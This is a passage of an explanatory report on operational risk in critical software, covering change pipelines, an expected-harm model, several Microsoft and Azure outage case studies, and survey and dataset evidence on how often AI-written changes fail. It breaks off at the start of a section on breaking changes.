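# AI and operational risk in critical software: how errors spread, and what testing, validation and human review do to contain them

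## Critical software, and how a change reaches it

Critical software is software whose failure stops an essential service or causes serious harm or loss. Banks, telephone networks, hospitals and cloud providers depend on it and change it constantly. Each change carries some operational risk, a banking term for the chance of loss when an organisation's own processes, people or systems fail. AI systems now write many of these changes. They also advise the engineers who make them, check the results, and in some places act directly on the running system.

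The damage often spreads well beyond the firm that owns the software. When a bug slowed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, on 16 November 2026, Bank of America and Citigroup customers who were dealing with Chase also had delays, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. In July 2026, a defect in the systems that keep time across Telstra's network disrupted mobile service, payment terminals and transport throughout Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra blames software defect for nationwide mobile outage*. Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed for hours in November 2026 after a fault arose during an upgrade. None of the three companies reported AI as a cause, and Microsoft said it had "no indication" that AI agents were responsible.

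All three cases are critical because of where the software is used. The same timekeeping program would be trivial in a hobbyist's workshop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted in 2021 that most definitions of critical software depend on context in this way, but it needed one based on the software itself for a presidential order on cybersecurity. NIST's *Critical Software Definition* explains that, under the order, a program counts as critical if its own properties make it likely to be critical in most uses. NIST's glossary entry, *critical software*, lists these properties, which include elevated privilege, control of access to data, and a direct dependency on a component with either of those. This report uses "critical" in the ordinary, context-based sense, but NIST's list is still a fair guide to where a small mistake can spread widely.

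### The stages of a change

A change is any alteration to production, the running system that real users depend on, as opposed to a test copy. It may be new code, a setting, a batch of data, a permission or a new server. Large firms make many changes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, examined over a million production changes from 2019, before AI coding tools, and its *Implementing technology change* reports an average of 35,000 per firm.

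In a hypothetical example, a bank's payments program checks each transfer with a separate fraud-detection program and waits up to ten seconds for a response. Customers complain that the app hangs, so a manager asks for the limit to be cut to two seconds.

The change request is a written record of what to alter, why, and what might go wrong. In a formal procedure, it may go to a change advisory board with members from security, operations, development and the business side. Under *Change management*, the procedure for the open-source payments platform Mojaloop, board members recommend whether to authorise each request and later review the changes that failed. Even at this stage something can be left out, for example if nobody asks what should happen to a transfer when the two seconds run out.

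An engineer then edits one line of a settings file and adds a few lines of code so that the program holds a transfer for manual inspection if no answer arrives in time. She submits these edits as a pull request, a proposed change that others check before it joins the shared code.

Automated tests run next. Unit tests check one piece of the program alone, integration tests run several pieces together, and regression tests repeat old cases to confirm that what used to work still does. Every firm in the FCA's sample used all three, though the FCA found heavy reliance on manual testing. In the bank's tests, a stand-in for the fraud-checking program answers instantly, so the new limit never takes effect and every test passes.

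A second engineer reviews the pull request, finds two seconds reasonable, and approves it. A larger change would probably also need the board's approval, but that may be a weaker check than it seems. Boards in the FCA's sample approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had rejected none all year.

The fault has passed every check and is now on its way to production, which makes it an escaped defect. It is also a latent defect, because it does no harm until particular conditions arise. Here they arise on payday, when the fraud check takes three seconds instead of the usual half second and the program will hold every transfer.

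The bank releases the change in stages. In a canary release, a small share of users or machines gets the change first, and engineers compare results before continuing. This limits the blast radius, the share of users, machines or services that one faulty change can affect. If the canary runs on payday, one customer in a hundred has a stuck transfer and the bank stops the release. But on a quiet Tuesday the results don't show the fault, so the bank releases the change to everyone.

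After that the bank depends on monitoring: automatic counts of errors, delays and held transfers, with an alarm when a count passes a threshold. When the alarm sounds on payday, the engineers perform a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. The ten-second limit is back within minutes, but the transfers already on hold stay there until staff release them. Participants in the FCA's workshops wanted rollback plans that firms had tested in advance and that covered what to tell customers in the meantime.

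Firms in the FCA's sample made over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, cutting short some of the usual checks. About 1.5% of these changes caused a new incident, slightly below the rate for other changes. However, the FCA suspected that some failures went uncounted because an incident was already open for the same problem.

### Four roles for AI

AI can enter this sequence in four places, and the consequences of a mistake differ in each.

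An AI model can write the change. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), from a company that sells measurement tools to software teams, reports that AI writes more than half of all merged code. In the bank's case, a model might have written both the new setting and the faulty lines around it.

AI can also advise an engineer, who then decides and acts. The engineer might ask what limit is sensible, or why transfers are stuck on payday. Bad advice can lead the engineer to write a defective change, or to spend an hour of an outage looking in the wrong place. Because the engineer writes the code, a count of AI-written lines doesn't measure this role.

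When AI checks the change, by generating tests or reading the pull request, its mistakes let existing defects through or overwhelm the reviewer with false alarms, but they don't create new defects.

AI can also act directly on production. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files or running commands. An agent with credentials for the running system can restart servers or change settings without a pull request, unless the organisation requires its actions to go through the same checks.

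Public arguments about AI and outages tend not to distinguish between these roles. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that faulty AI-generated code had led to outages at Amazon. In a statement quoted by the technology magazine Verdict, Amazon replied that only one recent incident "involved AI tools in any way", and that its cause was a user error which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. The newspaper's claim was about AI writing code. Amazon's reply covers AI in any role, but "involved" does not specify which role the tool played in that one incident.

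### Expected harm

A simple formula keeps these effects apart:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × H

N is the number of changes in some period, p the share that are defective, d the share of defects that checks catch before production, and H the average harm from each defect they miss. N × p is the number of defective changes, and N × p × (1 − d) is the number that reach production. Tests and review determine d. If tests catch 70% of defects and reviewers catch two thirds of the rest, d is 90%. Staged release, monitoring and rollback affect H because they act after a change reaches production.

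Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, 5% of them defective, and its checks catch 90% of the defects. Five defective changes enter the checks each week and 0.5 escape, or one every two weeks. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the number of changes, under several invented assumptions.

| Case | N per week | p | d | Escapes per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5% | 90% | 0.5 |
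| AI doubles changes, checks hold | 200 | 5% | 90% | 1.0 |
| AI doubles changes, checks strain | 200 | 5% | 85% | 1.5 |
| AI doubles changes, checks improve | 200 | 5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| AI doubles changes, fewer are defective | 200 | 2% | 90% | 0.4 |
| AI only helps with checking | 100 | 5% | 95% | 0.25 |

When the number of changes doubles and strained checks lower d from 90% to 85%, three times as many defects escape, because there are twice as many changes and the share of defects missed rises from 10% to 15%. If N doubles and p stays the same, holding escapes at 0.5 takes a catch rate of 95%, which halves the share missed from 10% to 5%.

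There is some evidence that checks come under strain. More machines can run more tests, but reviewers have the same number of hours as before. DORA, Google's DevOps Research and Assessment programme (no relation to the EU law with the same initials), calls the extra time people spend checking generated code a "verification tax". In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, heavier AI use was associated with both faster delivery and less stable releases. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a rising volume of changes where automated testing and feedback are weak. None of this evidence measures d, and no source here supports choosing 85% over 88% or 80%.

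AI can also raise N without writing code. Cheap AI searches find more security flaws to patch, and each patch is a change. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Qualys that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times the figure for the same month a year earlier. A security executive told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that emergency patches often go in without the full testing cycle, which would lower d just as N rises. Several prominent people link that month's outages to such patching. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner holds this view, and Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026) reports that the bank's chief executive blamed real-time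 AI cybersecurity patching for recent glitches. This explanation is plausible, but Chase named only a bug in its own systems, and IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* found no confirmed link between the incidents. Patching less is not an obvious remedy either, because an unpatched flaw also has an expected cost, which the formula leaves out.

By contrast, escapes fall in the last two rows of the table. If 2% of AI-written changes are defective, compared with 5% of human-written ones, the team ships twice as much and has fewer escapes than when it started. If AI writes nothing and only helps with checking, a rise in d to 95% halves the escapes. Whether AI increases or reduces escapes therefore depends on p and d, which organisations have to measure but seldom measure separately.

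The closest published formula to this one is in DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). It multiplies releases per year by the share that fail, the hours needed to recover, and the cost of an hour's downtime. DORA's illustrative firm makes 50 releases a year, of which 5% fail. Each failure takes four hours to fix at $100,000 an hour, so downtime costs the firm $1 million a year. With AI, it makes 56 releases, of which 6% fail, and the annual cost rises by $344,000. The extra releases alone account for $120,000 of the increase, and the higher failure rate accounts for the rest. DORA's single failure rate combines p and (1 − d), so a firm using this version could not tell whether its code or its checks had got worse. The hourly cost also covers only the firm's own losses. At a bank or a telephone company, customers and other businesses bear much of the harm, and H has to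 include them.

H also needs care because it averages very unequal events. A hundred escapes may each take up an hour of one person's time, and the next may stop payments for a day. Two organisations with the same expected harm can therefore have quite different worst weeks. The terms are also linked. A rise in N can lower d, as in the table, and a fault that is hard for a reviewer to see may be equally hard to find once it is live, which raises H.

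### Change failure rate and rework rate

Most evidence on software failures is reported as one of two ratios. The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a fault needing a fix or reversal. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, by DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, describes these as deployments that require immediate intervention. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made in response to an incident in production. In an example from the CD Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, a team that makes ten deployments, three of which are unplanned repairs, has a rework rate of 30%.

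DORA added the rework rate in 2024. According to Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, its researchers had come to think that the change failure rate was a proxy for how much repair work a team has to do, and they wanted to ask about that work directly. Neither rate is a good basis for ranking teams. Harvey warns against comparing a mobile app with a mainframe system, and against turning the measures into targets, because teams will game them. RedMonk, an analyst firm that has Google as a client, adds in *DORA 2025* that treating DORA's results as industry benchmarks "was always a mistake".

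The larger problem for critical software is that neither ratio measures harm. If every change in the table is its own release and every escape causes a failure, the team's change failure rate before AI is 0.5%. With doubled output and strained checks, the rate rises by half to 0.75%, but the number of failures triples. With doubled output and improved checks, the rate drops to 0.25%, but users suffer exactly as many failures as before. A latent defect affects neither ratio until it does damage. The rework rate also counts repairs, so an outage that takes five hasty fixes weighs five times as much as one that takes a single fix, regardless of which did more damage.

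Both ratios also leave out H, and the FCA's figures from 2019 give some idea of how much that matters. Only 1.6% of changes led to an incident, but that still amounted to more than 13,700 incidents, 14% of which affected customers. Changes were the root cause of 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents, but of 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

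## How a small change becomes a large outage

The size of a change does not reliably predict the harm it can do. Of Microsoft's outages in 2026, one began with a repair to a single device, another with a fix for one kind of server, and a third with a routine update to an internal program. Each grew through error amplification, in which a fault does more harm because copies of it multiply, because it spreads through dependent systems, or because such faults arise faster than checks can catch them.

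All three cases come from Microsoft because it publishes detailed accounts of its failures. They are good evidence of how faults spread, but not of how often this happens or whether other companies do better. AI was not reported as a cause of any of them. Times below are in UTC.

### A repair to one device cuts off a region

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rents out computing power from groups of datacentres called regions. On 23 July 2026, its engineers began repairing an optical device in the West US region, one of several devices that carry traffic between a datacentre and Microsoft's long-distance network. The repair was meant to reduce a risk to the network's reliability, according to Microsoft's final review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026).

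Before such a repair, software moves traffic off the device. Barua (2026), in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, explains that the software converts a maintenance request into instructions for machines and checks that at least one of two redundant paths stays healthy. This time, a defect in the part that works out the blast radius added every optical device leaving the datacentre to the job. (Microsoft's preliminary review had placed the bug in the conversion step. The effect is the same in both accounts.)

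The safety check should have stopped the job, but it approved it because it examined the devices one at a time. Suppose a datacentre has two paths, A and B. Either can be removed safely while the other remains, so the check approves each removal, even though removing both cuts the datacentre off. The check needed to test whether any path would remain after every device on the list was removed. Its designers had never planned for a request that covered a whole datacentre.

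At 14:44 the software withdrew the routes from many devices at once, and traffic could no longer enter or leave the West US region. Programs that communicated only within the region kept working normally.

Engineers took three hours to find the cause and begin to reverse it. The physical links still appeared healthy, and the symptoms resembled a routing problem between Microsoft and outside networks. Engineers stopped all physical work in the region, but they couldn't connect the outage with the repair because the preparation for the repair had not succeeded. Surfing Complexity guesses that the repair was therefore missing from the log of recent events.

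Azure's automated recovery system had detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but every attempt failed because the system relied on the connection that the change had cut. Engineers started their own rollback at 17:45 and finished it in 41 minutes. The last Azure services recovered at 19:41, almost five hours after the outage began.

Barua's company IncidentHub, which sells outage monitoring, counted 19 services from other providers that depended on Azure and acknowledged trouble. Sixteen still had open incidents after Azure had recovered. The count of 19 is probably low, since some providers don't name the supplier that failed. But some of the 16 may already have been working again, because engineers can leave an incident open while they watch a service that has recovered.

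Ordinary automation was enough to turn one repair into a regional outage, and the passages that Surfing Complexity quotes do not mention AI. A technician working by hand may disconnect one wrong device, but an error in the software that compiles the list of devices to disconnect can disconnect all of them.

Azure had a similar failure that February, when an automated security policy began switching off anonymous access to storage accounts that didn't need it. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that faulty data led the policy to include accounts that did need it so that virtual machines could download setup software. The policy went out region by region, as it should have, but a defect in its health assessment let the error spread quickly to many regions. In both incidents, the safeguard relied on a faulty analysis. A simple cap on the number of devices in one request would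 probably have stopped the West US job regardless of the analysis, though engineers would need a way to lift the cap for legitimate large jobs.

### A fix that did no harm for three months

Traffic to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of email, documents and meetings, first passes through gateway servers, which route it to the right service. In July 2026, Microsoft began rolling out a fix written specifically for these servers. The fix contained a latent defect but ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

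The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, such as a table of open connections, while other tasks wait. If tasks arrive faster than the lock becomes free, the queue grows until the server does little but manage it. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, described the failure in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, which can run more tasks at once. Microsoft's load tests, which imitate heavy use, mostly ran on weaker machines with fewer cores and used a different mix of traffic. The defect also went unnoticed during the weeks of gradual rollout because the conditions that triggered it did not arise.

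On 12 November, nearly 14% of the server capacity in one of Microsoft 365's two gateway systems was already out of service after an unrelated problem the day before. At 01:07, Teams, the meetings and chat program, switched to this gateway from the other one, which added load and changed the pattern of traffic. Such switches are routine, as Microsoft 365 keeps two gateways so that services can move between them when one has trouble. Nothing failed for another 15 hours, until traffic in the United States reached its daily peak and gateway servers began to hang.

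Microsoft's first public explanation mentioned only a problem during a network capacity upgrade and a more recent network change. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes it alongside the company's statement that the outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the later incident report also ruled out the use of AI tools. That is broader than denying that AI agents were involved. It also covers the writing of the July fix if "tools" includes coding assistants, but El Cronista's summary doesn't make clear whether it does.

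Latent defects accumulate in production, so where an outage needs two faults to coincide, the opportunities for one can grow faster than the number of changes. In an invented example, a company releases one latent defect every four weeks, and each lasts 16 weeks before something triggers it or somebody finds it. At any moment there are four defects in production, which form six possible pairs. If AI doubles the company's output and nothing else changes, there are eight defects and 28 possible pairs, though most pairs would never interact.

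### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascading failure, the loss of some parts overloads or breaks the others. Simple arithmetic shows how a system that looks healthy can be close to a cascading failure. Every figure in this example is invented except the 14%.

Take 100 identical servers, each running on average at 70% of what it can handle. Together they carry 70 servers' worth of work. The average load is the work divided by the number of servers still running:

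| Situation | Servers running | Work | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 14% of servers lost | 86 | 70 | 81% |
| 20% more traffic, no servers lost | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| 14% of servers lost and 20% more traffic | 86 | 84 | 98% |
| Another 5% of the remaining servers lost | 81.7 | 84 | 103% |

On a normal day, 30 servers can fail before the rest are full. If 14% of the servers are already missing, or traffic is 20% higher, 16 working servers can still fail. If both happen together, only two can. This fits Lamanna's statement that the missing capacity had no effect on its own.

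Once the average load exceeds 100% of capacity, each server failure makes the next more likely. If another 5% of the remaining servers fail, the average load rises to 108%, and after a further 5% it reaches 114%. When only 20 of the original 100 servers are running, each receives more than four times the traffic it can handle.

Real systems can fail sooner than this, because some machines are busier than the average and long queues form before a server is full. The July defect also lowered the load a server could survive. If, for example, it made servers hang at 90%, the system in the table would start to collapse at 98%, even without the extra 5% loss. The same servers running the older code might have been slow but kept working.

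One way to stop a cascade is to turn some requests away, which engineers call load shedding. In the example, if 5% of the remaining servers fail and the system rejects 5% of requests, the average load stays at 98%. Some users get an error message, but the others keep their service.

Microsoft's traffic management sent users from failed servers to the remaining ones. This usually works because a fault such as a broken disk doesn't move with the users. But when load causes the failure, redirecting users moves the cause to the remaining servers. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. (Lamanna gives this as a share of the whole fleet, El Cronista as a share of the servers in North America.) At 19:20, three hours after users first lost access, Microsoft worked out that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a surge in traffic.

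### Why the failure did not stay in one place

The gateway consists of thousands of separate capacity units across several regions. Barriers between the units should have confined the failure to one part of the system. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the barriers failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe.

The planned repairs suggest what the weakness was. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, gateway capacity divided into partitions, and changes to how the system distributes traffic. It also reports that the system moved traffic to healthy servers worldwide. A barrier between two groups of servers does little if the software that directs traffic can send one group's overload to the other. This explanation is inferred from the repairs, and the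 "separate issue" may have been something else.

Under stricter partitions, a group of servers that cannot pass its load to others has to keep more spare capacity, or turn users away during a local fault that a shared pool would have absorbed. Microsoft's arrangement handled small failures well but not this large one.

The shared gateway also explains why the outage affected some products more than others. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office programs recovered earlier than Exchange Online, the email service, because they could move off the faulty gateway and it could not. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* puts the main impact from 16:20 on 12 November to 16:10 the next day.

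Many organisations depended on that email. In Britain, hundreds of NHS hospitals, GP practices and community services had problems, and some cancelled operations or went back to paper records, according to International Business Times Australia. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online reporting. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the connectors that let their products read users' Microsoft email. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated total losses at about $7 billion, though such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what an hour without email costs.

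### Twenty times the traffic in Sweden Central

On 29 September 2026, the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, failed intermittently in the Sweden Central region for almost six hours. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) traces the outage to a planned update that cleared some caches.

When a customer sends a request to an AI model in this region, the service looks up that customer's account settings in a shared backend service. Other internal programs use the same backend, but they rarely need to query it because they keep caches, which store the results of recent lookups. At 09:38, during the region's busiest hours, Microsoft began updating one of these programs, and the update emptied its caches. Two further defects in how the program read its caches sent most lookups straight to the backend. By about 10:00, traffic to the backend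 was roughly 20 times its normal level.

A cache failure can easily cause a rise of this size. If a cache answers 95% of lookups, the backend normally receives the other 5%, so a complete cache failure multiplies the backend's traffic by 20. If the cache answers 99%, the multiple is 100, so the more lookups a cache normally answers, the larger the increase when it fails. These percentages are only illustrative, because Microsoft doesn't give the normal rate.

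The surge filled the backend's own cache and slowed its responses, so each network connection stayed open longer. The number of open connections is the rate of new ones multiplied by how long each lasts. If connections start at 20 times the usual rate and each lasts three times as long (the three is a hypothetical figure), 60 times as many are open at once. The machines reached their limit and could not open new connections, even to the database, which was working normally.

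At this point a safeguard began to prolong the outage. An automatic health check tested whether each running copy of the backend could connect to the database, and the platform restarted any copy that failed. Restarts couldn't fix the shortage of connections, and each one took another copy out of service. That left more work for the remaining copies, which then failed the same check. Programs that had received no answer resent their requests, which added to the load.

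Engineers had identified the connection timeouts by 11:30, but their standard measurements didn't show that the machines had run out of connections. They changed the number of copies and added computing power and memory, with little effect. At 15:40 they changed the health check so it no longer depended on reaching another system. The restarts stopped, and service recovered within 18 minutes.

Breaking the restart loop was enough to end the outage, and they did not trace the traffic to the morning's update until half an hour later, at 16:30. Investigators who look only for the change that started an outage can miss whatever is keeping it going.

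The review does not identify AI as a cause or explain how the two cache defects entered the code. The failed product was an AI service, but the same mechanism could have brought down any program that relies on shared account settings.

### When retries bring the fault back

Programs often repeat a request that fails, because many failures last only a moment. Suppose a program makes up to three attempts, and each fails independently with probability f. On average it sends 1 + f + f² requests. When 10% of attempts fail, the average is 1.11 requests, so retries add only 11% to the traffic. When 90% fail, the average is 2.71, so traffic almost triples when the service is least able to handle it. The increase is larger when programs call one another in a chain. If three programs in a row each make up to three attempts, one user request can become 27 calls to the service at the end.

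Retries turned the February storage incident into a second outage. When engineers restored access to the storage accounts, work that had been waiting for hours resumed at once. Much of it needed the same identity service, which gives programs their credentials. That service became overloaded in the East US region, and the routing system sent retries to West US, which overloaded the service there too.

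The second outage began because the repair of the first was taking effect. Engineers added capacity to the service twice, but the backlog of retries outgrew it. They then removed all traffic, let the machines recover, and brought the load back gradually. The second outage lasted about six hours, nearly as long as the first.

A smaller incident on 29 May followed a similar course. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that the Azure OpenAI Service began to recover at 12:40, but retries from a trusted internal program brought the fault back about two hours later. The program had no adequate limit on how many requests it could send. Engineers stopped the recurrence by moving the program's traffic to an isolated group of servers.

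Much older equipment can also fail under repeated connection attempts. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide after part of its air traffic control network became unstable. International Business Times UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that old telecommunications equipment had been receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The FAA steadied the network by blocking the two sites it suspected. Its head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though investigators had not yet established the root cause.

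### Recovery tools that need the system they repair

In West US, the automated rollback needed the network connection it was supposed to restore. A similar problem had delayed Microsoft's full recovery from an outage in January 2023. A command to one router caused every other router on the company's long-distance network to recalculate its routes, and traffic failed while they did so. ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?* quotes Microsoft as saying that the disruption also paused the automated systems for removing faulty devices and directing traffic. Most services had recovered by 09:00, but some paths kept losing data until engineers restarted those systems by hand.

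A defect that causes a failure can also stop the backup from taking over. On 24 April 2026, part of the system that distributes network settings in Azure's East US region suffered lock contention, and the platform tried to switch to a standby copy. The switch failed, and so did a manual attempt. According to Microsoft, a recent update had both increased contention and slowed the building of new copies. The problem had not appeared in earlier tests or in other regions with the same update.

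The rollback was incomplete in one of the region's three zones, but this went unnoticed for hours. The zone appeared to have recovered by 15:03, with its service available more than 99% of the time. Six hours later it became unstable again, and engineers discovered that the rollback had missed some of its machines. The whole incident lasted almost 12 hours.

In the Microsoft 365 outage, the recovery tools were intact but unsuited to the fault. Microsoft's usual methods of undoing a change work quickly on recent changes, but this one was more than three months old. According to iTnews, the company's automated recovery processes were not built for a failure on this scale, and each server that came back received so much waiting traffic that it hung again.

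Engineers wrote a new update that returned the code to its earlier state. According to El Cronista, they took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. They updated the servers in large groups, in some cases more than half of a region's servers at once. This was faster than using small batches, but a mistake in the update would have reached many servers before anyone noticed. Microsoft declared the incident resolved on 14 November, a day and a half after it began.

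Recovery from Azure's gateway failure of 30 September, the day after the Sweden Central outage, used a method that avoided this kind of dependence. A temporary pause on operating system updates had expired, and many gateways began updating within a short period. As they restarted, they all requested their settings from a control service that an earlier change had slowed, and it could not keep up.

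Some of these gateways connect customers' own networks to Azure, and they work in redundant sets so that one can carry traffic while another updates. The health check marked a gateway as ready before it had its settings back, so the update moved on to that gateway's partner, and for some customers neither gateway worked. This was the opposite of the error in Sweden Central, where the health check failed healthy servers.

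However, each gateway kept a local copy of the last settings that had worked. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways switched to these copies, which might have been slightly out of date, and restored their connections without the control service. Engineers took more than three further hours to repair that service.

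## How often AI-written changes fail

Evidence on what share of AI-written changes fail comes from developer surveys, studies of public code, and companies that sell tools to software teams, since single outages cannot show a rate. The evidence appears to conflict. In one large collection of public code, projects undid changes by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, about half as often as changes by people, but among one vendor's customers, incidents per merged change more than tripled as AI use grew.

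### What heavier AI users report

The 2025 DORA survey linked heavier AI use with faster delivery, better code and less stable releases. The link with better code is hard to reconcile with the instability.

DORA scored each respondent's AI adoption from their answers about how much they relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve problems. It then compared people with different scores who were otherwise alike in their traits, workplaces and working methods. The same people also reported the outcomes. One outcome, instability, combines the change failure rate and the rework rate. Another, code quality, is each person's opinion of the code behind the main application they work on.

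The links are modest. DORA plots them on a chart whose scale ends at 0.20 standard deviations, a common measure of how widely answers vary. If the link with instability were exactly 0.20 and two people were one standard deviation apart in AI adoption, the heavier user would report less stable releases about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. Still, DORA notes in its later report on return on investment that only individual effectiveness had a stronger link with AI adoption than instability did.

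Releases can become less stable even as code improves if checks catch a smaller share of defects. For example, if the share of defective changes falls from 5% to 4%, but checks catch 85% of them instead of 90%, failures in production rise from 0.5% of changes to 0.6%. DORA suspects something like this, because AI tends to produce larger batches of code, which are harder to review. Alternatively, respondents may overrate the code. DORA cites a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% while the developers believed that the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

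The survey cannot show that AI caused the instability. It captures one moment, so a team whose releases were already failing may have turned to AI to catch up, or a tight deadline may have led to both heavy AI use and rushed releases. DORA adjusts for differences between respondents that it thinks could distort the comparison, but this works only if it has identified the right ones and measured them well. For this reason, in 2025 it began calling its results comparisons rather than "effects", though it still writes in its summary that AI adoption "increases" instability.

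Another problem is that the adoption score includes trust. Developers probably trust an AI tool more when it writes good code, which would raise their scores and exaggerate the link between adoption and code quality. They probably trust it less when AI-written changes keep failing, which would lower their scores, so the true link between adoption and instability could be stronger than the one DORA found.

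DORA found no evidence that unstable releases did less harm to product performance, or added less to burnout, among heavier AI users. It was testing an argument some people make, that instability matters less when AI also speeds up repairs.

The survey is also a poor guide to AI agents. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in a largely unsupervised mode, so the results mostly reflect chatbots and code completion. The results may also have become outdated quickly. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% drop in throughput, the volume and speed of delivery. A year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with greater instability.

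Harvey, DORA's lead, told TechTarget that this order was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. A newer survey could show whether stability does follow, but in July 2026 DORA's website still listed the ROI report as its latest, which takes its findings on instability from the 2025 survey.

### What happened to agents' pull requests

Researchers can track the code itself instead of relying on self-reports. Three papers from 2026 do this with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five commercial AI agents and by people on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. All three use projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Because the papers share a dataset, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used a separate one.

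Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and 4,027 by people, opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. For each, a program searched the later history of the most-changed file for messages indicating a revert. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied the same agent pull requests at the earlier stage when projects decide whether to accept them.

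The table's last column multiplies the share of changes that were merged by the share of merged changes that were not reverted, so it is only an estimate.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Revert within 90 days of merging | Merged with no revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 78% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 58% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 53% |
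| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 46% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 38% |

Kraishan compares agents with people using odds ratios. The odds of a revert are the share of changes with a revert divided by the share without one, and an odds ratio below 1 means the agent's odds were lower than people's. The ratio was 0.50 for Codex and 1.31 for Devin, and chance would not easily explain either difference. The other three agents showed no statistically significant difference from people. The result for Claude Code is weak because it is based on only 267 merged changes and is consistent with odds anywhere from 40% lower than people's to 36% higher.

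A single average for AI-written code would be misleading because Codex supplied about three quarters of the five agents' merged changes. The revert rate across all five is about 7.7%, a third below the human rate. Without Codex it is about 13%, slightly above the human rate.

Codex's code may not account for all of its advantage. Kraishan drew the human sample from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, to compare people and agents in the same setting. But only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from those projects, and the revert comparison includes nearly all the merged changes he could trace. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between projects. The tasks also weren't randomly assigned, and Codex's users may have given it easier ones.

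The revert measure is also rough. It misses faults that someone repairs without using the word "revert". As Kraishan describes it, the measure could also count the revert of an unrelated change to the same file, which would raise the rate for busy files regardless of who wrote the change.

He searched the added code in 8,933 pull requests for patterns that can signal a security flaw, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was about eight times as long as the others. The patterns may be harmless, and the search would miss any flaw that depends on how the rest of the program works.

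### Rejected pull requests

Studies of reverts cover only changes that somebody accepted. Codex had the highest merge rate and the lowest revert rate, while Devin and Copilot had the lowest merge rates and the highest revert rates. If projects were only filtering out bad code, the opposite might be expected, with the fewest reverts for the agents rejected most often. Better code would explain Codex's results, but so would easier tasks, or users who discard an agent's failures before opening a pull request. The data cannot separate these explanations.

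Rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 unmerged pull requests from all five agents to find the main reason each had failed. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them, and another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests. Faults in the code accounted for 133, or 22%: 99 failed automated builds or tests, 19 were incorrect and 15 were incomplete. Some of the 228 may also have been faulty, but nobody had checked them closely enough to tell.

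The checks also caught the 99 build and test failures before merging. These failures add to the effort of using agents, but they are not escaped defects.

Acceptance varied with the task. Projects merged 84% of agents' changes to documentation, 79% of changes to the settings that run automated tests, and 74% of changes to the build configuration, which controls how source code becomes a working program. The rate was 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Ehsani and colleagues did not compare agents with people, so it is unclear from these figures which of them handle build configuration better. Some of the merged build changes may also be faulty, since a reviewer may approve a short configuration change because it looks harmless. A faulty build setting can affect every later release.

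### Agents do worse at some kinds of maintenance

A breaking change alters part of a program that other code relies on, for example by renaming a function. If an agent renamed the fraud-checking function in the bank's software, every program that still used the old name would fail until somebody updated it.

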